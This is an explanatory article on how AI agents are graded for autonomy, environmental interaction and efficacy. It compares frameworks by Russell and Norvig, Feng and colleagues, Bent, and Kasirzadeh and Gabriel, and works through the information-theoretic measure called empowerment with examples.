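# Levels of AI agent autonomy and of interaction with the environment, and how they are graded and tested

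## What an AI agent is, and what autonomy means

An AI agent is a software system that uses one or more AI models to observe an environment and take actions in it towards a goal. A chatbot asked about a tax form produces text, while an agent using the same model might open the tax authority's website, fill in the form and ask its user to check the figures before sending anything. Agents differ greatly in what they can perceive, how much they can change and how far they work without a person. Researchers and companies sort agents into levels in each of these respects, often by analogy with the levels used for self-driving cars. They use these levels to decide how to test an agent, what to let it do and how closely to watch it. The levels depend on what "agent" and "autonomy" mean, and people use both words for different things.

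### What counts as an agent

Researchers have long disagreed about what "agent" means. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the term's use in AI to a 1973 paper on a model of computing with "actors", and cites a 1999 textbook that already reported no universally accepted definition. The broadest definition in wide use comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* applies the word to anything that one can regard as using sensors to observe its surroundings and actuators to affect them. A robot acts through motors, and a program through screen output, files and network packets. Even a pocket calculator fits this definition, which Russell and Norvig accept because they intend it as a tool for analysing systems, not for separating agents from everything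 else.

That breadth is little help in deciding which systems a test or a rule covers, and the narrower definitions differ. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition with Anthropic's. OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that a large language model directs its own steps and tool use. A program that books flights unaided by following a fixed script would arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. Its drafters, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), acknowledge that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent" and instead list common features, chiefly some independent planning and action over several steps.

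Bent proposes three minimum conditions for an agent. It must make lasting changes to its environment that an observer can measure, pursue a goal through several steps while adapting as the environment changes, and keep some representation of the environment's state between interactions. The calculator and a basic chatbot do not meet these conditions. Most of the systems that people now grade for autonomy would, so the minimum is workable even for readers who would set it elsewhere.

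### The cycle of observation and action

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent that works on its user's computer. The user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate the windows of other programs while the user keeps using the same machine.

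What follows is a loop, and researchers write it down in a notation that they take from the study of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Time runs in steps, $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ At each step the environment is in some state $s_t$: the files on the disk, the open browser tabs, the contents of the websites that the agent can reach. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives the next observation. The rule for this move is the transition function,

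$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

which gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. It is a probability because the same action can turn out differently: a download may finish or time out. The state must include everything about the past that still makes a difference to the future, as Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter of their reinforcement-learning textbook that sets out this formalism.

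In the example, $o_0$ is the user's request. The agent's first action, $a_0$, is a web search. The browser now holds a page of results, which is part of $s_1$, and the agent reads the text of that page as $o_1$. It opens a promising report ($a_1$) and sees a login screen ($o_2$). It might ask the user for a password, in which case the next observation is the user's reply, or it might drop the report and look for a free dataset. Downloading a dataset adds a new file to the disk, which changes the state of the computer beyond that step. The agent runs some code on the file, observes an error message, corrects the code, and continues until a finished document is in the user's folder.

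The agent never sees the whole of $s_t$. It cannot see the text behind the login screen or the contents of a folder it has not opened, where the user may already have saved half of the sources. Researchers call such an environment partially observable. Russell and Norvig give the example of a vacuum cleaner with a local dirt sensor, which cannot tell whether there is dirt in the next square. For agents that work for people, the most important hidden information is often what the user wants. *Δτ-Bench* (2026), a test of agents whose tools change from one version to the next, uses a separate symbol, $u$, for the user's intent, which the agent typically cannot observe directly. The request in the example does not specify whether the user wants two pages or forty.

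Because a single observation reveals so little, the agent chooses on the basis of the history so far,

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's observations and actions in one run. Most methods for grading agents use trajectories or a score that an evaluator computes from them. In *Δτ-Bench*, for example, the score depends on the final state of the environment and on whether the agent satisfied the user's constraints.

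### Where the agent stops and the environment starts

To separate the agent from the environment in this loop, Sutton and Barto assign to the environment anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily. By this rule, even a robot's motors are outside the agent, because it can send them a signal but cannot directly set the arm's position.

The 2026 study *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* divides an agent that runs on a language model into a base model and a scaffold. The base model generates the text, and the scaffold is the software around it that manages its prompts and memory and routes its requests to tools. (Other writers call the scaffold a harness.) A tool is a function that the agent can call to observe or change its environment, such as a search engine or a code runner. The study treats tools as part of the environment because, if every agent has the same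 tools and environment, an evaluator can attribute a difference in results to the model or the scaffold.

A grade for an AI agent is hard to interpret without knowing which software it covers, because a whole system can be graded differently from its parts. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) assessed a system at the oil company ExxonMobil that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. In this system, a supervising agent passes requests to several specialised agents. Each specialised agent reached the third step of the company's five-step capability scale on its own. The whole system reached the fourth, because together the agents could turn a broad goal such as "find and fix data gaps" into a sequence of tasks and carry them out.

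An agent's user is whoever gives it its task, and need not be human. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot asks a specialised medical agent for information. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the medical agent asks a clarifying question, the roles stay the same, because the medical agent did not make the original request.

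In the notation, a message to the user is an action, and the user's reply is an observation. A trajectory therefore records how often the agent turned to its user and for what, but not whether the user was watching throughout, ready to step in.

### Autonomy, capability and tools

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They build five levels on that definition, from a user who operates the agent to one who merely observes it. Their argument for treating autonomy as a property of its own rests on a contrast between two agents. One can do nothing but call a calculator, yet it runs continuously in the background of an application and gets through large volumes of sums with nobody supervising. The other has many tools and could do far more, but its developers have made it ask for feedback so that its later actions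 suit the user. The calculator agent has more autonomy and the well-equipped agent has more of what Feng and colleagues call agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which a short list of tools restricts. (Tools also help to set an agent's efficacy, meaning how much it can change its environment.)

Capability, or how well an agent performs tasks when it tries, is also separate. Of two agents with the same browser and code runner, one may write a sound report while the other invents its references. Capability also does not determine autonomy. An agent with excellent test scores has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

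Feng and colleagues grant that capability influences autonomy, and the influence is hard to ignore in practice. A developer can remove every request for approval from a weak research agent, but if the agent then gets stuck at the first login screen, its user will soon be involved again. Autonomy is easier to separate from capability when the developer wants to limit it, because an agent can always be made to ask before acting, however capable it is.

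### Four things that "autonomy" can name

Autonomy most often means the absence of user involvement, but sources differ on what determines it. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design decision. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it by how the agent behaves. An agent with high autonomy decides and executes on its own, while one with low autonomy pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a property of a deployment rather than a fixed property of a model or system. On this view, autonomy depends on how the model behaves, how the user supervises it and how the company has designed the product, so one cannot grade it before anybody has used the agent.

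Other writers use "autonomy" to mean something closer to the hardest task that an agent can complete alone. Lassiter and Bent call it a capacity to operate without external guidance, which one tests by setting harder and harder tasks. The best-known figure of this sort, the "time horizon" from the nonprofit evaluator METR, measures capability under conditions of high autonomy, though people often read it as a measure of autonomy itself. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* answers "No" to the question of whether this is how long an agent can act autonomously. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate, and adds that the systems are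 usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve. An agent with a five-hour horizon might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours.

Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" in a third sense, which has little to do with users. They say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts (what it observes). Their example is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check that all is well, then comes out and drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again, and it will do so dozens of times. The wasp is unsupervised but has very little autonomy in this sense, because it cannot learn that its built-in plan is failing. Raji and Bashir found that many writers on the governance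 of agents still rely on this definition, in a wording that adds the agent's "learning processes" to its percepts. The definition is hard to apply to language models, because it is unclear whether what a model learned from its training data counts as its designer's knowledge or its own.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines autonomy most strictly, calling an agent autonomous only if nobody retains authority over it. If an owner can still revoke the agent's goals, it is a delegated agent, however long it runs by itself. Hardly any commercial product is autonomous by this standard.

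The two agents from Feng and colleagues' contrast come out differently under each meaning.

| What "autonomy" names | Calculator-only agent, unsupervised | Well-equipped agent that keeps asking |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of user involvement | High | Low |
| Hardest task completed alone | Low | Unknown until someone tests it without its user |
| Reliance on its own percepts | Low, if it follows fixed rules | Higher, if it revises its plans in the light of what it finds |
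| Absence of anyone with authority over it | None, while an owner can revoke its task | None, for the same reason |

The word "autonomy" on its own is best used to mean the extent to which an agent works without user involvement. "Capability", "adaptability" and "freedom from authority" are clearer names for its other meanings.

### Able, permitted, observed

Permission is separate from both autonomy and capability. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, treats capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and the place where it works. A robot that can run a warehouse by itself is not thereby authorized to work at the same level of autonomy in a care home. In a software example from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a research agent can technically put together a valid order to a stockbroker,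 but the limits on its authority forbid it to place one.

Zheng and colleagues use separate five-step scales for what an agent can do and what the company allows it to do. The drilling-data system is at the fourth step for capability, but the company lets it operate only at the third, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions. The company limits it because an unsupervised repair can corrupt other data downstream, not because the system lacks skill. It could also run at the second step, recommending repairs for people to carry out, and its capability grade would stay the same.

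To compare what agents can do with how people use them, Anthropic set METR's estimate for its model Claude Opus 4.5, a time horizon of nearly five hours, against usage records from its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent worked for a median of around 45 seconds before stopping, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the figures are not directly comparable, because METR's describes how difficult a task is for a human, while Anthropic's measure elapsed time. It still concludes that users give models less autonomy than they could handle. That is plausible, but the gap between five hours and 42 minutes does not measure how much less.

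Any grade therefore has to describe what the agent is able to do, what it is allowed to do, or what it has been observed doing. Suppose the research agent finds a report for sale, and the browser holds the user's saved payment card. The agent may be able to buy the report, the user may have forbidden purchases, and in every logged case the agent may have skipped such reports. None of these facts establishes the others. A lack of logged purchases does not prove that the agent is unable to buy things, although a single logged purchase would prove that it can. If purchases are forbidden only in the agent's instructions, any ability to make them remains until the card is removed from the browser.

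## Levels of what an agent can perceive and do

What an agent can do depends partly on its environment. The research agent from the earlier examples would have an easier job if it could see every file and web page at once and none of them changed while it worked. Computer scientists described environments in these terms long before language models could use tools, and their descriptions help explain why some forms of interaction are harder than others.

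### Properties of environments

Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) distinguishes environments by five properties. An environment is fully observable if the agent's sensors give it the complete state, or at least everything relevant to its choice of action. The observation then equals the state, $o_t = s_t$, so the agent can act on the latest observation alone. In a partially observable environment, the agent must also remember earlier observations, as a driver changing lanes remembers what they last saw in the mirror.

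An environment is deterministic if the present state and the action determine the next state, so that $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = 1$ for exactly one $s_{t+1}$. An agent that can also observe the whole state could plan all its actions in advance and carry them out without observing again. In a nondeterministic environment, it has to check what each action did. Whether an environment counts as deterministic can depend on what the agent knows, so Russell and Norvig recommend judging from the agent's point of view. Poker, for example, is deterministic for a player who can keep track of the order of the cards in the deck, and nondeterministic for everyone else.

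A static environment stays the same while the agent deliberates. A dynamic one can change during that time, so the agent must keep observing while it decides and weigh the benefit of further thought against the delay. An episodic environment consists of separate rounds in which earlier actions make no difference, so the agent need not think ahead. A discrete environment, such as chess, has a limited number of distinct observations and actions. Driving is continuous, since a steering wheel can turn to any angle.

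Russell and Norvig rate some familiar environments as follows.

| Environment | Fully observable | Deterministic | Episodic | Static | Discrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess without a clock | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Backgammon | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poker | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Part-picking robot | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Taxi driving | No | No | No | No | No |

The web is unpredictable, more like taxi driving than chess. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) notes that pages and responses differ from one run to the next, and that companies deliberately add variation when they test several versions of a page, personalise content or block bots. It calls this unpredictability "catastrophic" for agents that carry out plans with many steps. That is fair for an agent that follows a fixed plan. If each of twenty steps has an independent 95% chance of going as planned, the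 whole plan works with a probability of only $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. But an agent that checks each result and adjusts can recover from many such surprises, so "catastrophic" is too strong in its case.

### Six forms of interaction

Surveys of language-model agents use these properties but do not agree on an order of difficulty. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists eight pairs of attributes, such as single-agent and multi-agent, and does not rank the combinations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) orders five "interaction styles", but by how developers prompt and train the model, from a plain question to training on rewards. The order below combines distinctions from several surveys and is not an agreed standard.

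| Form of interaction | Example: an agent asked about flights to Lisbon |
|---|---|
| Answer without feedback | It names likely airlines from what its model learned in training |
| Single tool call | It queries a flight search once and reports the results |
| Repeated calls with feedback | It finds no direct flight, so it tries other dates and airports |
| Lasting changes | It books a seat and adds the trip to the user's calendar |
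| An environment that changes by itself | A storm closes the airport while it compares flights |
| Other people or agents | Another traveller's agent is trying to book the same last seat |

An agent can produce an elaborate answer without feedback. Li and colleagues call an interaction open-loop when the agent chooses all its actions from the first observation, $o_0$, instead of from the growing history $h_t$. One of their examples is HuggingGPT, an early system that passed parts of a task to specialised models. It planned the whole sequence from the user's request and did not revise the plan during execution, so later steps went ahead even if an early one went wrong.

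For a tool call, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, use the notation

$$\text{Exec}(d, u; s) \rightarrow (f, s').$$

Running tool $d$ with arguments $u$ in state $s$ returns feedback $f$, such as text or an error code, and leaves the environment in state $s'$. Early research, such as Toolformer, concentrated on training models to make one such call correctly, which required recognising what a request needed and formatting the call. For a flight search, the model had to choose the search tool and fill in the dates and airport codes.

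Once an agent makes many calls, its choices depend on one another. It has to decide which tools to use, in what order, which calls can run at the same time, and what to do when one fails. Ten tools and five calls give $10^5$ sequences, even before counting the choice of arguments. Many of these cannot be carried out. In an example from *Agent-World* (2026), a project that builds practice environments for agents, an agent cannot look up an online order's details until it has created the order and received its number. Other calls are independent and can run at the same time.

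Early agents made their calls one after another, which ruled out parallel work and let early mistakes accumulate. According to Xu and colleagues, newer systems often plan the calls as a graph of dependencies. One of them, ADaPT, attempts a task directly and splits it into smaller tasks only if it fails. Long runs produce more text than a model can usefully take in, so many agents replace the records of finished subtasks with short summaries.

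More calls are not always better. Xu and colleagues express the aim of training as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{task}} - \lambda \cdot \text{Cost}(\tau)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for the task and $\tau$ is the trajectory. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily fees, delays and risks count against success. In their survey, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, report diminishing returns from additional calls.

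Mistakes are more serious when actions make lasting changes. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how environments respond to agents, treats web search as stateless and a computer's command line as stateful, because the command line's internal state changes with each action. *Agent-World* splits the state into an environment part, $s^E$, and a dialogue part, $s^H$. A reply to the user changes only the dialogue part, so $s^E_{t+1} = s^E_t$, while a tool call can change both. An agent that repeats a flight search wastes a few seconds, but one that repeats a booking may pay for two seats, so it must track what it has already done. Parallel calls also become risky, since two of them may find the same last seat available and both try to book it.

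In all these forms, the environment can stay unchanged while the agent thinks, and Huang and colleagues found that most environments for training agents still work this way. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) measures what an environment that keeps changing demands by training a small language model to play the video games Frogger and Snake. The games advanced after a set number of tokens, the word fragments that a model generates as it reasons. At the fastest pace, they advanced every 50 tokens, whether or not the model had chosen an action.

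A model trained only on a version that paused for each decision lost at least 97% of its reward at this pace. In Snake it scored 0.02, even on the kinds of task it had practised. Another copy scored 0.85 after training in real time, where new observations arrived while it reasoned and the pace gradually increased. Skill in a static environment evidently does not carry over by itself to a changing one. The test covered only two arcade games and one small model, so it does not show how much the largest current agents would lose.

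When several agents act at once, the next state depends on all their actions together:

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^1_t, \ldots, a^N_t).$$

According to *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), other agents are harder to deal with than ordinary randomness because they keep revising their behaviour. An agent can learn the fixed odds of a dice roll, but an offer that worked yesterday may fail today in the same situation. The agent may also need to negotiate, share information or detect deception. Li and colleagues cite a cooking simulation in which agents with separate ingredients and different information must talk to each other to finish a dish, but they found that most existing environments are limited to a single agent.

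### Where the order breaks down

Each form in this order usually demands more than the one before, but not always, because a static environment can be very hard to observe. The cards in a poker game do not change while a player thinks, but the player cannot see most of them. A programmer's files may also stay unchanged while the cause of a bug is in one that the agent has not opened.

The forms can also occur without the ones listed before them. HuggingGPT made many tool calls without using their results to revise its plan. A single call can delete a database, making a lasting change without a feedback loop. An agent that only watches share prices deals with a constantly changing environment without altering it.

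Other agents are one reason an environment may be dynamic, as Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne note in their lecture slides, also titled *Intelligent Agents*. The last two rows of the table therefore overlap, but neither property implies the other. A storm can make an environment dynamic even if no other agent is present, and chess without a clock is static even though there is an opponent, because the game does not change while a player thinks.

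*Gaia2* (2026), a test environment in which emails and other events arrive regardless of what the agent is doing, varies what the agent can observe separately from what changes. It can be set to notify the agent of user messages only, of emails, messages and calendar events, or of everything. The same events can occur under all three settings, and only the agent's view of them differs. A list of the forms of change and observability that an agent can handle is therefore more informative than a single number.

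### Bent's three levels

Bent's framework grades the agent itself. A system must first meet the three minimum requirements described earlier, which concern lasting effects, goals and memory of the environment's state. Bent then rates it as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (how well it maintains its state and memory over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy.

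A system at the threshold level of environmental interaction has a defined set of actions and a basic model of its surroundings. Bent's example is a factory arm that identifies specific parts and picks them up from predefined locations. An intermediate system takes in several kinds of input and chooses actions to suit the context, like a delivery robot that changes its path around obstacles. An advanced system combines actions in new ways in unstructured surroundings, such as a household robot that follows spoken instructions and selects the right utensils for each recipe.

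A system's ratings can differ across dimensions. Bent places a standard robot vacuum cleaner at the threshold level for environmental interaction but at the intermediate level for autonomy, because it works unsupervised for long periods and returns to its charger when its battery runs low. Like the calculator-only agent, it has a narrow range of actions but a fair amount of autonomy.

The levels of environmental interaction depend mainly on how flexibly the agent can act, which is different from how difficult its environment is. Russell and Norvig rate a part-picking robot's environment as hard on four of their five properties, yet Bent puts a factory arm that does a similar job at her lowest level. The two ratings are compatible because Bent grades the arm's range of responses rather than the difficulty of the problem.

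However, Bent's levels also depend on the environment, which goes from structured to semi-structured to unstructured, and the two criteria can conflict. She rates the characters of Smallville, a simulated village run on language models, as "intermediate to advanced". They move around, use objects and coordinate with each other, but the village is a structured sandbox.

The framework also has no numerical test. Bent describes her ratings as purely illustrative and leaves measurement to future research. She does not say how many tools an advanced agent must combine, or how often it must succeed. Counting tools would be a poor test, because an agent whose only tool runs commands on a computer can do far more than one with fifty tools that each look up a single fact.

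Bent acknowledges that chatbots with tools are a borderline case. In her view, they may qualify as agents if their tools have real effects, they keep a clear representation of state, and they show goal-directed behaviour "beyond simple pattern matching". Evaluators can easily check the effects. A chatbot that can only search the web fails this condition, however many searches it runs, because it makes no lasting change to the web. It would meet the condition if it could also edit a calendar. The pattern-matching condition is much harder to apply, because two evaluators could read the same trajectory and disagree. A more practical test would be whether the system changes its next steps when a tool returns something unexpected.

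### A coding agent on both schemes

The coding agent Claude Code can read code, edit files, run commands, search the web and use external services, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. In its glossary, Anthropic describes the agent's cycle as gathering context, taking action, verifying results and repeating until the task is done. If a test fails after an edit, the agent can read the error and edit again, so it handles repeated calls with feedback. It also makes lasting changes, since the edited files remain after the run.

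Whether Claude Code faces a changing or shared environment depends on where people use it. On one developer's laptop, the code usually doesn't change while the model reasons, and Schneider and colleagues describe coding in general as naturally static. In a shared repository, colleagues or other agents may alter the same files as it works. The user can also interrupt at any point to redirect the work. Testing is needed to determine how well Claude Code copes with such settings, since its list of tools shows only that it can operate in them.

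Claude Code meets Bent's minimum requirements because it changes files, adjusts its steps to the results, and has a scaffold that loads stored memory. Its environmental interaction looks advanced when judged by its actions, because it can combine commands in new ways to deal with an unfamiliar bug. Judged by its surroundings, it is closer to intermediate, because program files and commands follow strict formats. Bent rated the Smallville characters "intermediate to advanced", and that rating would be fair for Claude Code too, though it is vague.

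Both placements describe what Claude Code is able to do with all its tools, not what a particular user permits.

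## Levels of how much an agent can change its environment

A list of tools shows what kinds of action an agent can take, but not how much effect those actions have. A program that recommends shares and one that buys them may use the same model and price data, but only the second can lose money by itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define efficacy as an agent's ability to perceive and causally affect its environment. Efficacy is one of four dimensions in their profile of an agent, along with autonomy (graded from A.0 to A.5), goal complexity and generality.

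### The efficacy matrix

For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy depends on how much control the agent has within its environment and how consequential that environment is for human life and well-being. They grade control in four steps. An observation-only system cannot modify anything. An agent with minor impact, labeled "constrained" in the matrix, has few actions or only weak ones, and its effects are usually local and temporary. An agent with intermediate impact can make substantial, lasting changes to several parts of its environment. An agent with comprehensive impact can reshape its environment in many respects and has nearly full control of it.

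They also distinguish three kinds of environment. A simulated environment, such as a computer game, has strict boundaries, and its operator can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its output and decide what to do. In a physical environment, the agent acts directly on tangible objects, and nobody can simply reset the results.

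| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

Apart from the observation-only row, each level in the matrix equals the grade of impact, counted as 1, 2 or 3, plus the environment, counted as 0, 1 or 2. One step up in impact therefore raises the level as much as one step up in environment, so full control of a simulation and constrained action in the physical world are both E.3. It is hard to see why these should rank equally, since a robot arm with three movements can break someone's wrist, while a program that can rewrite every rule of its own game harms nobody. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the levels as heuristics for use before deployment. They accept that the weights may need adjusting, and that speed, scale and reversibility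 could be added.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that something unable to influence its environment is not an agent, so a system at E.0, the observation-only level, falls outside their own definition. E.0 is also hard to reach in a mediated environment. For example, a fraud monitor that cannot block payments still has an effect once a clerk acts on its alerts.

### Four systems on the matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade four systems. They state the levels and describe the environments, and the impact grades below follow from the matrix.

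| System | Environment | Impact | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Simulated | Constrained | E.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | Mediated | Constrained | E.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Mainly mediated | Intermediate | E.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | Physical | Intermediate | E.4 |

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, can affect only the course of a game. ChatGPT-3.5 can influence what people think and decide, but it cannot act online. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also affects the world mainly through people, though it can operate a browser and send requests to other programs. A Waymo car drives in real traffic, where its actions affect passengers and other drivers in ways it often cannot undo. Its impact is rated no higher than intermediate because it can only drive.

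AlphaGo's grade is open to dispute. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the capability half of efficacy as the level of control over outcomes. AlphaGo has much control over who wins, so by that standard its impact would be comprehensive and its level would be E.3, the same as Claude's. They grade its impact as constrained because it cannot change the rules or structure of the game. This is sensible if efficacy is meant to be separate from skill, but then "control over outcomes" cannot be taken literally.

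Since tools and surroundings affect efficacy so much, the same model can have very different efficacy levels in different products. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that efficacy rises steeply when a company builds an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users. The matrix doesn't account for the number of users, so ChatGPT-3.5 is at E.2 however many people use it.

### Agents that act directly through software

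Many current agents fit none of the three environments. For example, an agent that sells shares through a broker's software is not in a simulated environment, because the money is real. The environment is not mediated either, because the exchange's computers match the order without anyone interpreting it, and it is not physical, because the agent does not handle tangible objects. Email is a mixed case. A message to a colleague seems mediated, because it has no effect until the colleague reads it, but a message to an automated address may cancel an order without any person reading it.

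Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain why efficacy needs grades by contrasting a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars, but they never place the second adviser on the matrix. Of their four cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the closest to it. They note that its requests to other programs shape the world "more directly", but still treat its environment as primarily mediated. Their examples of E.5 include controllers of critical infrastructure, which are also software but control physical equipment.

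If the trading agent has intermediate impact, it is at E.3 if its environment counts as mediated and at E.4 if it counts as physical. E.3 is also the level of an adviser whose recommendations have intermediate impact through the people who follow them, so the mediated reading removes the contrast between the two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish environments because they differ in whether changes persist, whether they are reversible and what they mean for others. A stock market is more like a road than a chat window in all three respects, so the physical reading fits their reasons better.

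A simple fix would be to rename the third column "direct" and use it for every real environment where the agent's output takes effect without a person in between. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then move up to E.4 wherever its tools let it make purchases or submit forms by itself. The column would no longer separate a bank transfer from a car crash, but those differ in severity, which a two-way split between software and physical objects captures poorly.

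### Empowerment as a measure of control

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest empowerment as a formal measure for the rows of the matrix. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) devised it in *Empowerment* to express how much control an animal or robot has over what it will later perceive. They treat the environment as a communication channel, where the agent sends a signal by acting and receives it through its sensors. Empowerment is the largest amount of information the agent could send through this channel.

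The calculation starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For an action $A$ and a later observation $O$,

$$H(O) = -\sum_o p(o)\log_2 p(o), \qquad I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A).$$

$H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the observation, and $H(O \mid A)$ is what remains of it for someone who knows the action. The difference, $I(A;O)$, is the mutual information between the two. Empowerment over $n$ steps is its maximum over all ways of choosing the actions:

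$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a_t,\ldots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t,\ldots,A_{t+n-1};\,O_{t+n}).$$

An agent has four buttons, each of which reliably opens a different door. If it presses each button with probability $\tfrac14$, the uncertainty about which door will open is $4 \times \tfrac14 \times \log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Knowing which button was pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 2 bits. No other way of choosing buttons does better, because the uncertainty about four outcomes cannot exceed 2 bits. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), an introduction to the measure, shows that in a world without noise, empowerment is always the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. If two of the buttons opened the same door, the agent would have $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

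Noise reduces empowerment. A two-position switch that always works gives 1 bit. If the switch does the opposite one time in ten, someone who knows which way the agent set it still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the result, so empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits.

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, because the formula takes a maximum. An agent that always presses the first button sends no information, but its empowerment is still 2 bits.

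A read-only agent that receives a fixed stream of data has an empowerment of 0, because nothing it does alters what it sees. But if it can choose which of four files to open, its action determines its next observation, and its empowerment is 2 bits. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's remark that empowerment approaches zero for observation-only agents is therefore not true of every agent that only reads. It would be true if empowerment were defined using the later state of the files instead of the later observation, because reading doesn't change the files. The original definition also doesn't count effects that the agent never perceives. An agent that sends a letter and gets no reply or confirmation gains no empowerment from it, however much the letter affects the person who opens it.

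### From bits to bands

Klyubin and colleagues' experiments produced empowerment values as high as 4.322 bits, for a simulated creature whose sensor had 20 possible readings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead describe empowerment as a number between 0 and 1 and divide that range into bands: constrained impact (below 0.33), intermediate impact (from 0.33 up to 0.67) and comprehensive impact (0.67 and above). Placing the four-button agent's 2 bits on this scale requires dividing them by a maximum, and the result depends on which maximum is chosen.

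One candidate comes from *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), which notes that an agent choosing among $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions at each of $T$ steps can have at most $T\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$ bits of empowerment. Dividing by this bound gives the four-button agent $2/2 = 1$, which is comprehensive impact, but an ordinary light switch also scores 1. An agent with 1,024 commands that lead to 32 distinguishable results scores only $5/10 = 0.5$, although it can do far more than the switch. The ratio measures how few of an agent's actions are redundant, which is not what the bands are meant to express.

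Dividing by the logarithm of the number of possible environment states comes closer to the idea of full control. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves disks between three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Four disks have 81 possible arrangements, or about 6.34 bits. If all the disks start on one rod, a single move can produce two new arrangements, and an illegal move changes nothing. That makes three outcomes and a ratio of $\log_2 3 / \log_2 81 = 0.25$, which is constrained. With 15 moves the player can reach any arrangement, so the ratio is 1 and the impact is comprehensive. The rating rises two bands because the evaluator looked more moves ahead, although the player and starting position are the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel specify neither a divisor nor a number of steps, and nobody can count the states of an environment like the web.

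Even well-normalised empowerment would not measure the stakes. A switch in a video game and a switch in a power grid both give 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues consider this an advantage, since nobody has to decide what each state means before calculating. But it is a serious drawback for grading risk, because an agent that can turn each of 20 decorative lamps on or off has 20 bits, while one that can cut the power to a hospital has 1. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant trying to increase a person's empowerment may choose an interface with wide influence over things irrelevant to all of the person's possible goals, rather than one that would let them attain every goal. Empowerment may help with the rows of the efficacy matrix, but the columns depend on a judgement about what matters to people.

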